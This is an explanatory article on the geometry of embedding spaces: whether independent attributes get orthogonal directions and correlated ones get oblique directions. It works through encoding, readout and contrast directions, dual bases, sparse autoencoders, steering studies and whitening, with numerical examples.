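# Orthogonal and oblique directions: how embedding spaces represent independent and correlated attributes

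## Background on attributes, directions and angles

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network uses to represent a word, a text or an image. The 300 numbers of a typical word embedding locate a point in a 300-dimensional space, just as two numbers locate a point on a map. Language models have such vectors at their input, their output and every layer in between. An attribute is a property that can vary between items, such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a document or the grammatical number of a noun. Researchers also call attributes concepts or features.

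Neural networks often store an attribute as a direction in embedding space. For example, a more positive review has an embedding shifted in roughly the same direction, whatever the review is about. The linear representation hypothesis is that this holds in general. It is often accompanied by a second idea, that the directions of attributes that vary independently are at right angles, and those of attributes that tend to occur together are at oblique angles.

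### Word vectors and the additive model

The best-known evidence that embedding spaces represent attributes as directions comes from the word vectors of 2013. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks on about six billion words of Google News text to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. The resulting vectors supported arithmetic that Mikolov and others had already noticed in earlier vectors. Subtracting the vector for man from the vector for king and adding the vector for woman gives a vector whose nearest word is queen. Similarly, Paris minus France plus Italy gives a vector near Rome. The difference between two word vectors is their offset, and the arithmetic works to the extent that the offset from king to queen matches the offset from man to woman.

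On a test of 19,544 such questions, the best vectors gave exactly the expected word about 66% of the time, with synonyms counted as errors. But the search skipped the words that appeared in the question, so a correct answer of "queen" means only that it was the nearest of the remaining words. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the standard test a flawed measure of regularities and replaced it with two others. One tests whether offsets between two broad classes, such as countries and capitals, point in similar directions even when the pairs are mismatched (France with London). The other tests whether the offsets of correctly matched pairs have more in common than those of mismatched pairs. By these stricter measures, several popular sets of word vectors did encode regularities.

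A simple formula captures the idea behind the offsets:

x = b + z1·a1 + z2·a2 + ...

Here x is the embedding of an item, b is a baseline common to all items, z1 is the strength of the first attribute in this item, and a1 is the encoding direction of that attribute, the vector that a model adds when the attribute rises by one and all else stays fixed. (The best direction for reading an attribute off an embedding can be a different one.) Let the first attribute be gender, +1 for feminine and -1 for masculine, and the second royalty, +1 for royal and -1 for not. Then:

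- king = b - a1 + a2
- man = b - a1 - a2
- woman = b + a1 - a2
- queen = b + a1 + a2

King minus man leaves 2·a2, and adding woman gives b + a1 + a2, which is queen. The angle between a1 and a2 does not affect this calculation, so successful analogies are evidence that attributes combine by addition, but not that their directions are at right angles.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why text produces this structure. It treats each word as a list of attributes valued +1 or -1 and assumes that each attribute affects which other words appear nearby, independently of the other attributes. Embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence rates then follow the additive model exactly. The theory also explains an earlier finding that the king and queen analogy survives when researchers delete every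 joint occurrence of such pairs from the corpus. The deleted entries are too few to disturb the overall pattern. Real words fit these assumptions less neatly, and many have several meanings. For images, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) reports that the embeddings of current vision models split only partially into a sum of one part per attribute.

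### Dot products, lengths and angles

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For u = (3, 4) and w = (5, 0), it is 3·5 + 4·0 = 15. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for both u and w. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

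Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. The vector v = (4, -3) is orthogonal to u, since 3·4 - 4·3 = 0. Vectors that are neither orthogonal nor parallel, such as u and w, are oblique.

Adding v to any embedding leaves its dot product with u unchanged, because v is orthogonal to u. Adding w, which is not orthogonal to u, raises that dot product by 15. If the dot product with u measures some attribute, moving an embedding along w also changes that attribute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that one can change two features independently only if their directions are orthogonal. It gives an example from word vectors in which doctor minus man plus woman lands near nurse, so changing the gender also changes the profession. The rule assumes that the same vector is used both to change an attribute and to measure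 it.

### Embeddings on a sphere

Many models scale every embedding to length one, which places all of them on the surface of a sphere. CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and captions in a shared space, typically does this. The dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding is then the cosine of the angle between them.

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) collects three reasons for giving all embedding vectors the same length. First, it makes training more stable. Second, training usually converts dot products into probabilities, and without a fixed length a network could make those probabilities arbitrarily sharp by stretching all its vectors, without arranging them any better. Third, vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, where a tight cluster forms a cap that a single flat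 cut can separate from everything else, whereas a cluster in the middle of ordinary flat space may have neighbours on every side.

On the unit sphere the natural distance between two points is the angle between them. Adding a direction to an embedding pushes it off the sphere, so moving along a direction there means adding and then rescaling. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write the operation as

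y = r·(x + α·s) / |x + α·s|

where s is a direction of length one, α is the size of the step, r is the original length of x and the bars denote length. Start at x = (1, 0) and add s = (0, 1) with α = 1. The sum is (1, 1), which rescales to about (0.71, 0.71), a turn of 45 degrees. The same step again turns the vector by only 22.5 degrees. Equal additions thus produce unequal turns, although the path itself is simple: by a lemma in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), it follows the shortest arc on the sphere from x towards s.

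Rescaling removes a vector's length, which seems to lose little information about attributes. Aparin and Gaintseva tested sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness in seven language models, whose internal vectors vary in length. Linear classifiers given only a vector's direction did nearly as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length stayed near chance. Length did affect how fluently a model wrote after its vectors were pushed strongly along a direction.

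Scaling every embedding to length one also limits which angles between encoding directions are compatible with an exact additive model. Suppose the model held exactly on the unit sphere for two attributes, with all four combinations of +1 and -1 present. The four embeddings would be the corners of a parallelogram with sides 2·a1 and 2·a2. A plane cuts a sphere in a circle, and a parallelogram with all its corners on a circle is a rectangle, so a1 and a2 would have to be orthogonal, however strongly the two attributes were correlated. If the encoding directions are oblique, the additive model can hold only approximately for unit-length embeddings.

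### Correlation, independence and superposition

Correlation measures how far two attributes rise and fall together, in a straight-line fashion, across a stated set of items. Take two attributes valued +1 or -1, each of them positive in half of the items, and let them agree in 75% of items:

| | Second attribute +1 | Second attribute -1 |
|---|---|---|
| First attribute +1 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| First attribute -1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

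Both attributes have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 where they agree and -1 where they differ, so the correlation is 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5.

Two attributes are independent when the value of one gives no information about the other. The attributes in the table are not independent, because learning that the first is +1 raises the chance that the second is +1 from 50% to 75%. If they were independent, each cell would contain 25% of items and the correlation would be zero. Zero correlation is equivalent to independence when both attributes have only two values, but independence is the stronger condition when they have more.

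Correlation is itself a cosine, which partly explains the appeal of the picture. If we write out the values of each attribute over eight items that fit the table, the two lists agree in six places and differ in two, so their dot product is 4. Each list has length √8, so the cosine is 4/8 = 0.5, which equals the correlation. But these lists have one coordinate per item, while encoding directions belong to the embedding space, and the definitions don't require the angles in the two spaces to match.

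In superposition, a space represents more attributes than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, so some of the attributes' directions must overlap. When two directions overlap, one active attribute can change the value read for the other. This effect is called interference.

### Where the picture came from

The argument that related items should have overlapping representations is older than word vectors. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) considered networks that represent each item by a pattern of activity over many shared units. They noted that orthogonal patterns would prevent any interference between stored items, but would also remove automatic generalisation, which they considered one of the most interesting properties of such networks. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like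 onions will think it more likely that gorillas like them too. A network with similar patterns for the two apes generalises in the same way, because the changes to its connections that store the fact about chimpanzees also alter its response to gorillas.

In a single linear unit, the response to a pattern is the dot product of that pattern with a vector of connection strengths. If learning adds a small multiple of the chimpanzee pattern to those strengths, the response to the gorilla pattern changes by that multiple of the dot product between the two patterns. The response therefore stays the same if the patterns are orthogonal and changes more the more they overlap. Interference and generalisation are both this effect, which is harmful when the items are unrelated and useful when they are alike. Hinton and colleagues also described how a network could correct itself. If gibbons and orangutans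 turn out to dislike onions, further learning removes the link between liking onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, but keeps the link to the part specific to chimpanzees.

Hinton pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that early demonstrations depended on the experimenter to choose suitably similar patterns. The vectors of 2013 were instead learned from plain text. The 1986 argument also concerned the patterns of whole items, such as two apes, rather than the directions of attributes. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) extend it to attributes in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They distinguish random overlap, which arises because a network in superposition has more features than dimensions, from overlap that reflects a real relation in meaning. They suggest that removing the second kind may distort what a model represents.

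### Two claims to test

The picture comes down to two claims about encoding directions:

1. If two attributes are independent, their directions are orthogonal.
2. If two attributes are correlated, their directions are oblique.

Neither claim implies its converse. If a network placed all its attributes at right angles, including correlated ones, the first claim would hold, but a right angle would not indicate independence. In a network with too few dimensions to keep all unrelated attributes orthogonal, every correlated pair might be oblique, as the second claim requires, but many unrelated pairs would be oblique too, so an oblique angle would not indicate correlation.

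Some writers confuse the claim that independent attributes have orthogonal directions with its converse. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) argues that almost all pairs of representations are "semantically independent by default" because almost all pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. By that reasoning, almost any two randomly drawn vectors would be independent in meaning, whatever they represented.

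The first claim has some support from theory. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, when every combination of attributes is equally common, each attribute's direction is at right angles to the others. Uselis and colleagues also derive orthogonal directions, but they start from the premise that a model must recognise familiar attributes in combinations absent from its training data. Their argument does not assume that the attributes are independent, so it implies that correlated attributes would also have orthogonal directions, which contradicts the second claim.

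According to *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that correlated features in their small toy models tended to occupy orthogonal dimensions. Researchers cannot observe an encoding direction, so they estimate it from data, commonly by subtracting the mean embedding of items without an attribute from the mean embedding of items with it. Zhou and Gerych (2026) point out in *ConceptBasis* that when two attributes occur together in the data, these estimates lean towards each other even if the underlying directions are exactly orthogonal.

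## Encoding directions and readout directions

Subtracting one mean embedding from another is only one way to find the direction of an attribute, and other methods estimate other vectors. Three are in common use:

- The encoding direction is the attribute's own vector in the additive model, such as a1 for gender.
- The readout direction is the vector whose dot product with an embedding gives an estimate of the attribute.
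- The contrast direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of items with and without the attribute.

The angle between two attributes depends on which of these vectors a researcher compares. The two claims to test are about encoding directions, but many measured angles are between readout or contrast directions.

Encoding and readout directions reveal different things about a model. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) explains the difference for networks that classify images. The dot product of a readout direction for boats with the embedding of each patch of a picture shows where any boat is. Moving the embeddings along the encoding direction for boats shows how strengthening the boat concept changes the network's prediction.

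The encoding and readout directions of a signal can be far apart, as a simple example from brain imaging shows. In Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, one sensor picks up a signal of interest s plus a heartbeat d, and another picks up only the heartbeat, so the recording is (s + d, d). The encoding direction of the signal is (1, 0), because a rise in s changes only the first sensor. The dot product of the recording with (1, 0) is s + d, which still includes the heartbeat. The readout direction (1, -1) gives (s + d) - d = s exactly. Its weights on the two sensors are equal in size, although the second sensor doesn't pick up the signal. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who mistook such weights for a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

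### How researchers estimate each vector

The most direct way to estimate an encoding direction is to use controlled pairs, which are items that differ in only one attribute. The difference between the two embeddings in a pair shows what the attribute adds. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) made such pairs from skin photographs with and without a printed timestamp, X-rays of hands at two levels of brightness, and computer-generated birds with one body part changed. Controlled pairs are harder to make for text, where changing the sentiment of a review also changes its words.

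Readout directions usually come from linear probes, which are classifiers that predict an attribute from a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates. The probe's weights are the readout direction. Computing a contrast direction requires only labelled items and a subtraction, with no trained classifier.

Pahde and colleagues compared probe weights and contrast directions with the directions from their controlled pairs. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, the contrast direction was closer to the direction from the pairs, while the probe better separated images with the attribute from those without it. A probe's weights also have to cancel unrelated variation in the embeddings, like the heartbeat above, which turns them away from the encoding direction.

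*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports a similar difference in language models. It used true and false statements about cities to estimate two truth directions, one by contrast and one with a probe, then added or subtracted each inside the model while the model judged translations of Spanish words. The effect was scored on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the contrast direction scored 0.77 and the probe's direction only 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. Contrast directions are not always better for changing outputs, though. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and the probe's direction did slightly better at making true statements seem false.

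### Correlated attributes with orthogonal encoding directions

Zhou and Gerych pointed out that the contrast directions of correlated attributes lean towards each other, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose a model encodes two attributes along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that an item with values z1 and z2 has the embedding (z1, z2). The attributes are those of the earlier table, with values of +1 or -1 and a correlation ρ of 0.5.

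Among items whose first attribute is +1, the second is +1 in 75% and -1 in 25%, which averages to 0.5. The mean embedding of these items is therefore (1, 0.5), and the mean embedding of items whose first attribute is -1 is (-1, -0.5). Subtracting gives (2, 1), so the contrast direction of the first attribute is proportional to (1, 0.5), and the contrast direction of the second is proportional to (0.5, 1). The dot product of these vectors is 1 and each has length √1.25, so their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The contrast directions are about 37 degrees apart, although the model encodes the attributes at right angles.

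For any correlation ρ, the cosine in this example is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). When the correlation is weak, the cosine is about twice the correlation, so ρ = 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.2.

One remedy is to compare only items that have the same value of the second attribute. Among items whose second attribute is +1, the two means are (1, 1) and (-1, 1), and their difference is (2, 0), which has the correct direction. A regression that predicts the embedding from both labels at once finds the same direction using all the data. Both remedies correct only for attributes that the researcher has labelled.

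Photographs of faces show the same pattern as the example. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) computed contrast directions for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, had similar directions. The directions for beards and neckties, both common in pictures of men, were also oblique. Erogullari and colleagues attribute this to overlapping representations in the network, but a network with perfectly orthogonal encoding directions could produce similar cosines. They then adjusted the directions with a penalty on nonzero cosines, which made them almost exactly orthogonal with little loss in their ability to separate images. This does not show how the network encodes the attributes either, because the penalty pushes the directions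 towards right angles whatever the encoding.

If the correlation is known, it is possible to work back from the contrast directions. Let the encoding directions have equal length and cosine c, and write t for 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). The cosine between the contrast directions is then

(c + t) / (1 + c·t)

When ρ = 0.5, t = 0.8, and the contrast directions are orthogonal only if c = -0.8. So if two correlated attributes have orthogonal contrast directions, that is evidence against orthogonal encoding. The formula assumes that no third attribute is correlated with either of the two, which is rarely true of real data.

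### Oblique encoding directions and the dual basis

Now let the encoding directions be a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8), which have length one and cosine 0.6. An item with z1 = 2 and z2 = -1 has the embedding 2·(1, 0) - (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, -0.8). The dot product of this embedding with a1 is 1.4 rather than 2 because the second attribute contributes -0.6, an effect called interference.

A better readout for the first attribute has a dot product of 1 with a1 and 0 with a2. If we call it r1 = (p, q), the first condition gives p = 1 and the second gives 0.6 + 0.8q = 0, so q = -0.75. The same method gives the readout for the second attribute:

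- r1 = (1, -0.75)
- r2 = (0, 1.25)

On the embedding (1.4, -0.8), r1 gives 1.4 + 0.6 = 2 and r2 gives -1, both correct. The vectors r1 and r2 form the dual basis of a1 and a2. Each readout in a dual basis is orthogonal to every encoding direction except its own.

The cosine between r1 and r2 is -0.9375/(1.25·1.25) = -0.6, whereas the cosine between the encoding directions is 0.6. Someone who looked only at the readouts might wrongly conclude that the model represents the two attributes as opposites.

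Oblique encoding therefore does not have to cause confusion between attributes. Every attribute has an exact readout as long as no encoding direction is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as attributes. Three different directions in a plane cannot have exact readouts, because the readout for each would have to be orthogonal to the other two, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to both.

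Exact readouts amplify noise. Both r1 and r2 have length 1.25, so equal random noise in each coordinate affects the reading 1.25 times as much as it would with a readout of length one. The factor is 1/√(1 - c²), where c is the cosine between the two encoding directions. It rises to about 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99.

The table shows the cosines between the vectors of two attributes in the two examples, and in a third case where correlation and oblique encoding cancel each other in the contrast directions:

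| Case | Encoding | Exact readout | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal encoding, correlation 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Oblique encoding, correlation 0 | 0.6 | -0.6 | 0.6 |
| Oblique encoding, correlation 0.5 | -0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A trained probe may not find the exact readout. Suppose the embeddings with orthogonal encoding and correlation 0.5 also have independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The second coordinate then gives evidence about the first attribute, and the best linear estimate of that attribute has weights proportional to (1, 0.29). By symmetry, the weights for the second attribute are proportional to (0.29, 1), and the two weight vectors have a cosine of 0.53. Probes trained on noisy embeddings can therefore make orthogonally encoded attributes look oblique, just as contrast directions do.

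### From readout weights to encoding directions

Haufe and colleagues derived a general rule that turns readout weights, which they call filters, into encoding directions, which they call patterns. If the columns of a matrix W are the readout directions, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and S is the covariance matrix of the readout scores, the patterns are the columns of

A = Σ W S⁻¹

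Only these patterns make the part of the embeddings that the scores don't explain uncorrelated with the scores. When there are as many independent scores as dimensions, A is the inverse of the transpose of W, so the patterns are the dual basis of the filters.

For a single attribute with readout w, the rule becomes a = Σw/v, where v is the variance of the score. Doumanoglou and colleagues use this version to estimate encoding directions in vision networks, assuming that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute. This assumption fails in the example with orthogonal encoding and correlation 0.5, where Σ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and the exact readout of the first attribute is (1, 0). Here v = 1, so the rule gives a = (1, 0.5), which is the contrast direction again. But if we apply the rule to both attributes together, W is the identity matrix and S equals Σ, so A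 is also the identity matrix. Its columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the true encoding directions. The rule removes the effect of a correlation only if the calculation includes both attributes.

Conversely, multiplying a contrast direction by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix gives the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the means of two groups differ by (3, 0), and the noise within each group has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of -0.30. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the second coordinate, whose mean is the same in both groups. In the simulated data, that coordinate had a correlation of only 0.04 with the group labels, but using it to cancel noise raised the correlation of the classifier's score with the labels from 0.83 to 0.92.

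Filters and patterns are guaranteed to be proportional only if the scores are uncorrelated and the embedding coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances. Haufe and colleagues note that brain recordings rarely have uncorrelated coordinates. They also point out that patterns are only as reliable as the readouts used to compute them, so if the readouts mix several attributes, the patterns will too.

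### Sparse autoencoders and correlated attributes

A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It is a network trained to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Each of its units, called latents, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector is a readout direction that determines how active the latent is. The decoder vector is an estimate of an encoding direction, and the latent adds it to the reconstruction. In a tied autoencoder the two vectors are the same.

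When an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are attributes, it tends to merge correlated attributes. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with two attributes at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and an autoencoder with a single latent. The first attribute was present in 25% of items. The result depended on how the second was related to it:

- When the attributes were independent, the latent matched the first attribute alone.
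- When the second attribute occurred only together with the first, the latent leaned towards the second.
- When the second was merely more common alongside the first (20% against 10%), the latent also leaned towards it, unless training strongly penalised activity.
- When the second was less common alongside the first (10% against 20%), the latent leaned away from it.

This happens because training minimises squared error, and reconstructing both attributes imperfectly gives a lower average error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both attributes exactly in the last two cases.

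When one attribute occurs only together with another, an extra latent does not solve the problem and usually leads to feature absorption. For example, a latent for US cities may stay inactive for Detroit, while a latent for Detroit adds both the US-cities direction and its own. The decoder vectors are then oblique even if the underlying attributes are orthogonal.

To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They added 64 new latents to each, continued the training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors shifted along the new latents' decoder directions and along random directions. The vectors shifted more along the new latents' directions at every size, and the difference was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. Random directions may be too weak a baseline,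 since decoder vectors could also shift more along directions that the model uses often during ordinary training.

The angles an autoencoder learns also depend on whether it is tied. In a tied autoencoder with vectors of length one and no other adjustments, two attributes that are active together can be read without interference only if their directions are orthogonal. An untied autoencoder can keep oblique decoder vectors and learn encoder vectors close to their dual basis. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, tested both designs on the small language model Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active at a time. In the tied version, pairs of latents that were often and strongly active together had decoder cosines near zero or slightly negative. In the untied version, such pairs tended to have positive decoder cosines, while each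 latent's encoder vector had a dot product near zero with the other's decoder vector. The encoder vectors only approximate a dual basis, because each set of active latents has its own dual basis and the encoder uses the same vectors for every set.

Embeddings from the same model can thus yield orthogonal or oblique directions for attributes that occur together, depending on the design of the autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams do not claim that the model itself uses either set of directions.

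They also argue that a cosine alone is a poor measure of interference, because two overlapping directions interact only when both are active. They define the effective interference of two latents as

I = ρ·π·M

where ρ is now the cosine between the decoder vectors rather than a correlation, π is how often both latents are active, and M is the average product of their activities when they are. A pair with cosine 0.6 that is active together in 1% of items, with an average product of 4, has an effective interference of 0.024. A pair with cosine 0.1 that is active together in 20% of items, with an average product of 2, has 0.04, although its directions are much closer to a right angle. During training, the overall overlap between decoder vectors rose while effective interference fell from its peak, because the autoencoders reduced overlap mainly between latents that were active together.

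### Detecting a property and changing behaviour

Two directions at right angles to each other can both detect a property perfectly. For example, if the property adds (1, 1) to an embedding and nothing else varies, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) each detect it perfectly.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found something similar in a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones, and compared two detectors of invented things. The first was a contrast direction computed from the model's 2,304-dimensional internal vectors at the end of each question. The second came from the output weights, which contain one vector for each word or word fragment the model can produce. They subtracted the average vector of confident opening words, such as "The"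 and "Paris", from the average vector of cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Both detectors separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

Galeone and colleagues built a third direction from words that begin refusals, such as "cannot", minus words that begin compliant answers. Neither detector was aligned with it. Its cosine was 0.12 with the word-based detector and -0.06 with the contrast direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

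The value of 0.12 probably results more from the word lists than from the model. "I" is on the positive side of both word-based directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors of all the listed words were orthogonal and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. This overlap may also be why four models gave similar values, from 0.12 to 0.20.

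The evidence is mixed on whether the refusal direction controls behaviour better than the detectors. Adding the contrast direction during generation made the model refuse less and make up more answers, although that direction was a perfect detector. But adding the word-based detector reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% of the questions about invented things. In a comparison on 20 such questions, adding the word-based detector raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while adding the part of the refusal direction orthogonal to that detector raised them to 80%, a difference of one question.

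Galeone and colleagues also found one vector that both detected and controlled a behaviour. The model normally put code-formatting marks around JSON, a standard text format for data. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the formatting marks from the output vector for an opening brace. The resulting vector distinguished answers with the marks from answers without them, and adding it removed the marks from every answer. A contrast direction for the same behaviour was nearly orthogonal to this vector, so a small cosine between a detector and a controlling direction does not show that a behaviour is hard to control.

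## When the angle between two directions equals a correlation

In the earlier example with eight items, the correlation between two attributes was the cosine of the angle between their lists of values. The same holds for any two attributes once we subtract each list's mean from its values. In a chapter on vector geometry for epidemiologists, Tu and Gilthorpe credit this result to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it in 1915 to study how the correlation coefficient varies from sample to sample.

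We must subtract each list's mean before we can read the cosine as a correlation. Lipshitz gives an example with two lists of exam scores, (56, 42, 63, 39, 52) and (100, 74, 97, 59, 72). The cosine between the raw lists is 0.995, but exam scores are almost always positive, so any two such lists point in broadly the same direction. After we subtract the means, 50.4 and 80.4, the cosine is 0.87, which is the correlation. If we reordered the second list to pair the best score on one exam with the worst on the other, and so on, the correlation would be -0.99, but the cosine between the raw lists would still be 0.93.

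These lists belong to a different space from embeddings. *way number eight of looking at the correlation coefficient* (2019) illustrates the difference with a baby's height and weight at eight visits to the doctor. In an ordinary scatter plot, the axes are height and weight, and each visit is a point. If each visit is an axis instead, the space has eight axes and only two points, one for height and one for weight. The cosine between the vectors to those points is 0.991, the same as the correlation. Statisticians call this second space person space or subject space because the items measured are often people.

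An embedding space is like the scatter plot, with items as points. Given 10,000 reviews, each embedded as 768 numbers, the sentiment of the reviews is a vector with 10,000 coordinates in subject space, while the direction that encodes sentiment in the embedding space has 768. Fisher's result applies only to the vectors in subject space.

### The correlation between two readouts

Readout directions connect the two spaces, because the dot products of a readout with all the embeddings form a list with one score per item. Let u and v be two readouts, x an embedding, m the mean embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so uᵀv is another way to write the dot product u·v. The correlation between the two lists of scores follows in four steps:

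1. The score u·x has the mean u·m, so the centred score is u·(x - m).
2. The product of the two centred scores is uᵀ(x - m)(x - m)ᵀv.
3. The average of (x - m)(x - m)ᵀ over all items is Σ, so the covariance of the scores is uᵀΣv. By the same argument, their variances are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv.
4. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

corr(u·x, v·x) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

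The cosine of u and v is the same expression without Σ. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, the scaling factor cancels and the correlation equals the cosine.

The cosine of the angle between two readouts equals the correlation between their scores for every pair of readouts only if the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. If the two are always equal, orthogonal readouts have uncorrelated scores. Readouts that each pick out a different coordinate are orthogonal, so all the coordinates must be uncorrelated. The sum and difference of two coordinates are also orthogonal readouts, and the covariance of their scores is the difference between the two coordinates' variances, so all the variances must be equal.

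For example, suppose the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The readouts (1, 1) and (1, -1) are orthogonal, and their scores are the sum and the difference of the coordinates. The scores have a covariance of 4 - 1 = 3 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is 3/5 = 0.6. They are positively correlated because both include the first coordinate, which varies more than the second. The readouts (1, 1) and (1, -4) have uncorrelated scores, with a covariance of 4 - 4 = 0, but the cosine between these readouts is -0.51, an angle of about 121 degrees.

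The formula gives the correlation between two attributes only if u and v are accurate readouts of them. The earlier example had encoding directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and uncorrelated attributes of variance 1. The exact readouts in that example have a cosine of -0.6, and the formula correctly gives a correlation of zero. If we used the encoding directions as readouts instead, the scores would have a correlation of 0.88, all of it due to interference.

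### Whitening

Whitening changes the coordinates so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity, and the cosine between two readouts then always equals the correlation between their scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean embedding from every embedding.
2. Rotate the axes to the principal directions of the data, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has variance 1.
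4. Rotate the axes back.

Steps 2 to 4 together multiply each centred embedding by the matrix Σ^(-1/2). Encoding directions are differences between embeddings, so they are multiplied by the same matrix. Readouts must be multiplied by its inverse, Σ^(1/2), for their scores to stay the same apart from a constant.

In the example, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, so whitening halves the first coordinate of each embedding and doubles that of each readout. A centred embedding (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), the readout (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and the score remains 3. The readouts (1, 1) and (1, -1) become (2, 1) and (2, -1), whose cosine is (4 - 1)/5 = 0.6, which equals the correlation of their scores. The uncorrelated readouts (1, 1) and (1, -4) become (2, 1) and (2, -4), which are orthogonal.

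After whitening, two positively correlated attributes have readouts at an acute angle but encoding directions at an obtuse one. For example, suppose (1, 1) and (1, -1) are the exact readouts of two attributes. Their encoding directions are then (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5), which are also orthogonal. Whitening turns these encoding directions into (0.25, 0.5) and (0.25, -0.5), whose cosine is -0.6.

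When two attributes account for all the variation in a two-dimensional space, the cosine of the angle between their whitened encoding directions equals the negative of their correlation. Uncorrelated attributes therefore have orthogonal encoding directions after whitening, whatever the angle between them was before. A researcher can infer from a right angle in the whitened space that the attributes are uncorrelated, but can't infer the angle between their directions in the model's original coordinates.

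It is debatable how much the model's own coordinates mean. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that if the next step of a network is linear, we can multiply all its embeddings by any invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by the inverse of D without changing the output. Cain did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two embeddings changed by 0.13 on average, and roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours were different. In a network trained on small photographs, the cosine changed by 0.05 on average, and the neighbours changed by a similar amount.

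This freedom is smaller in most language models because they rescale each internal vector according to its size before the next linear step. An arbitrary D would change those sizes, and so the output. Even where the freedom is complete, whitening is only one possible choice of coordinates, but it gives the angles between readouts a definite statistical meaning.

That meaning depends on which vectors supply the covariance matrix and on whether their mean is subtracted. The same two readouts can have different correlations on film reviews and on news articles, and some researchers whiten with the covariance of a language model's output vectors instead. Cain defines Σ as the average of hhᵀ, where h is an embedding, without subtracting the mean, so whitened cosines equal the correlation only if the mean embedding is zero. Otherwise the mean distorts them, as it does the cosine between the raw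 exam scores.

### Anisotropy

Real embeddings rarely vary equally in every direction. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy, but they use the word for two different conditions. In one, the embeddings have a large mean, so they lie in a narrow cone to one side of the origin. In the other, a few directions contain most of the variance.

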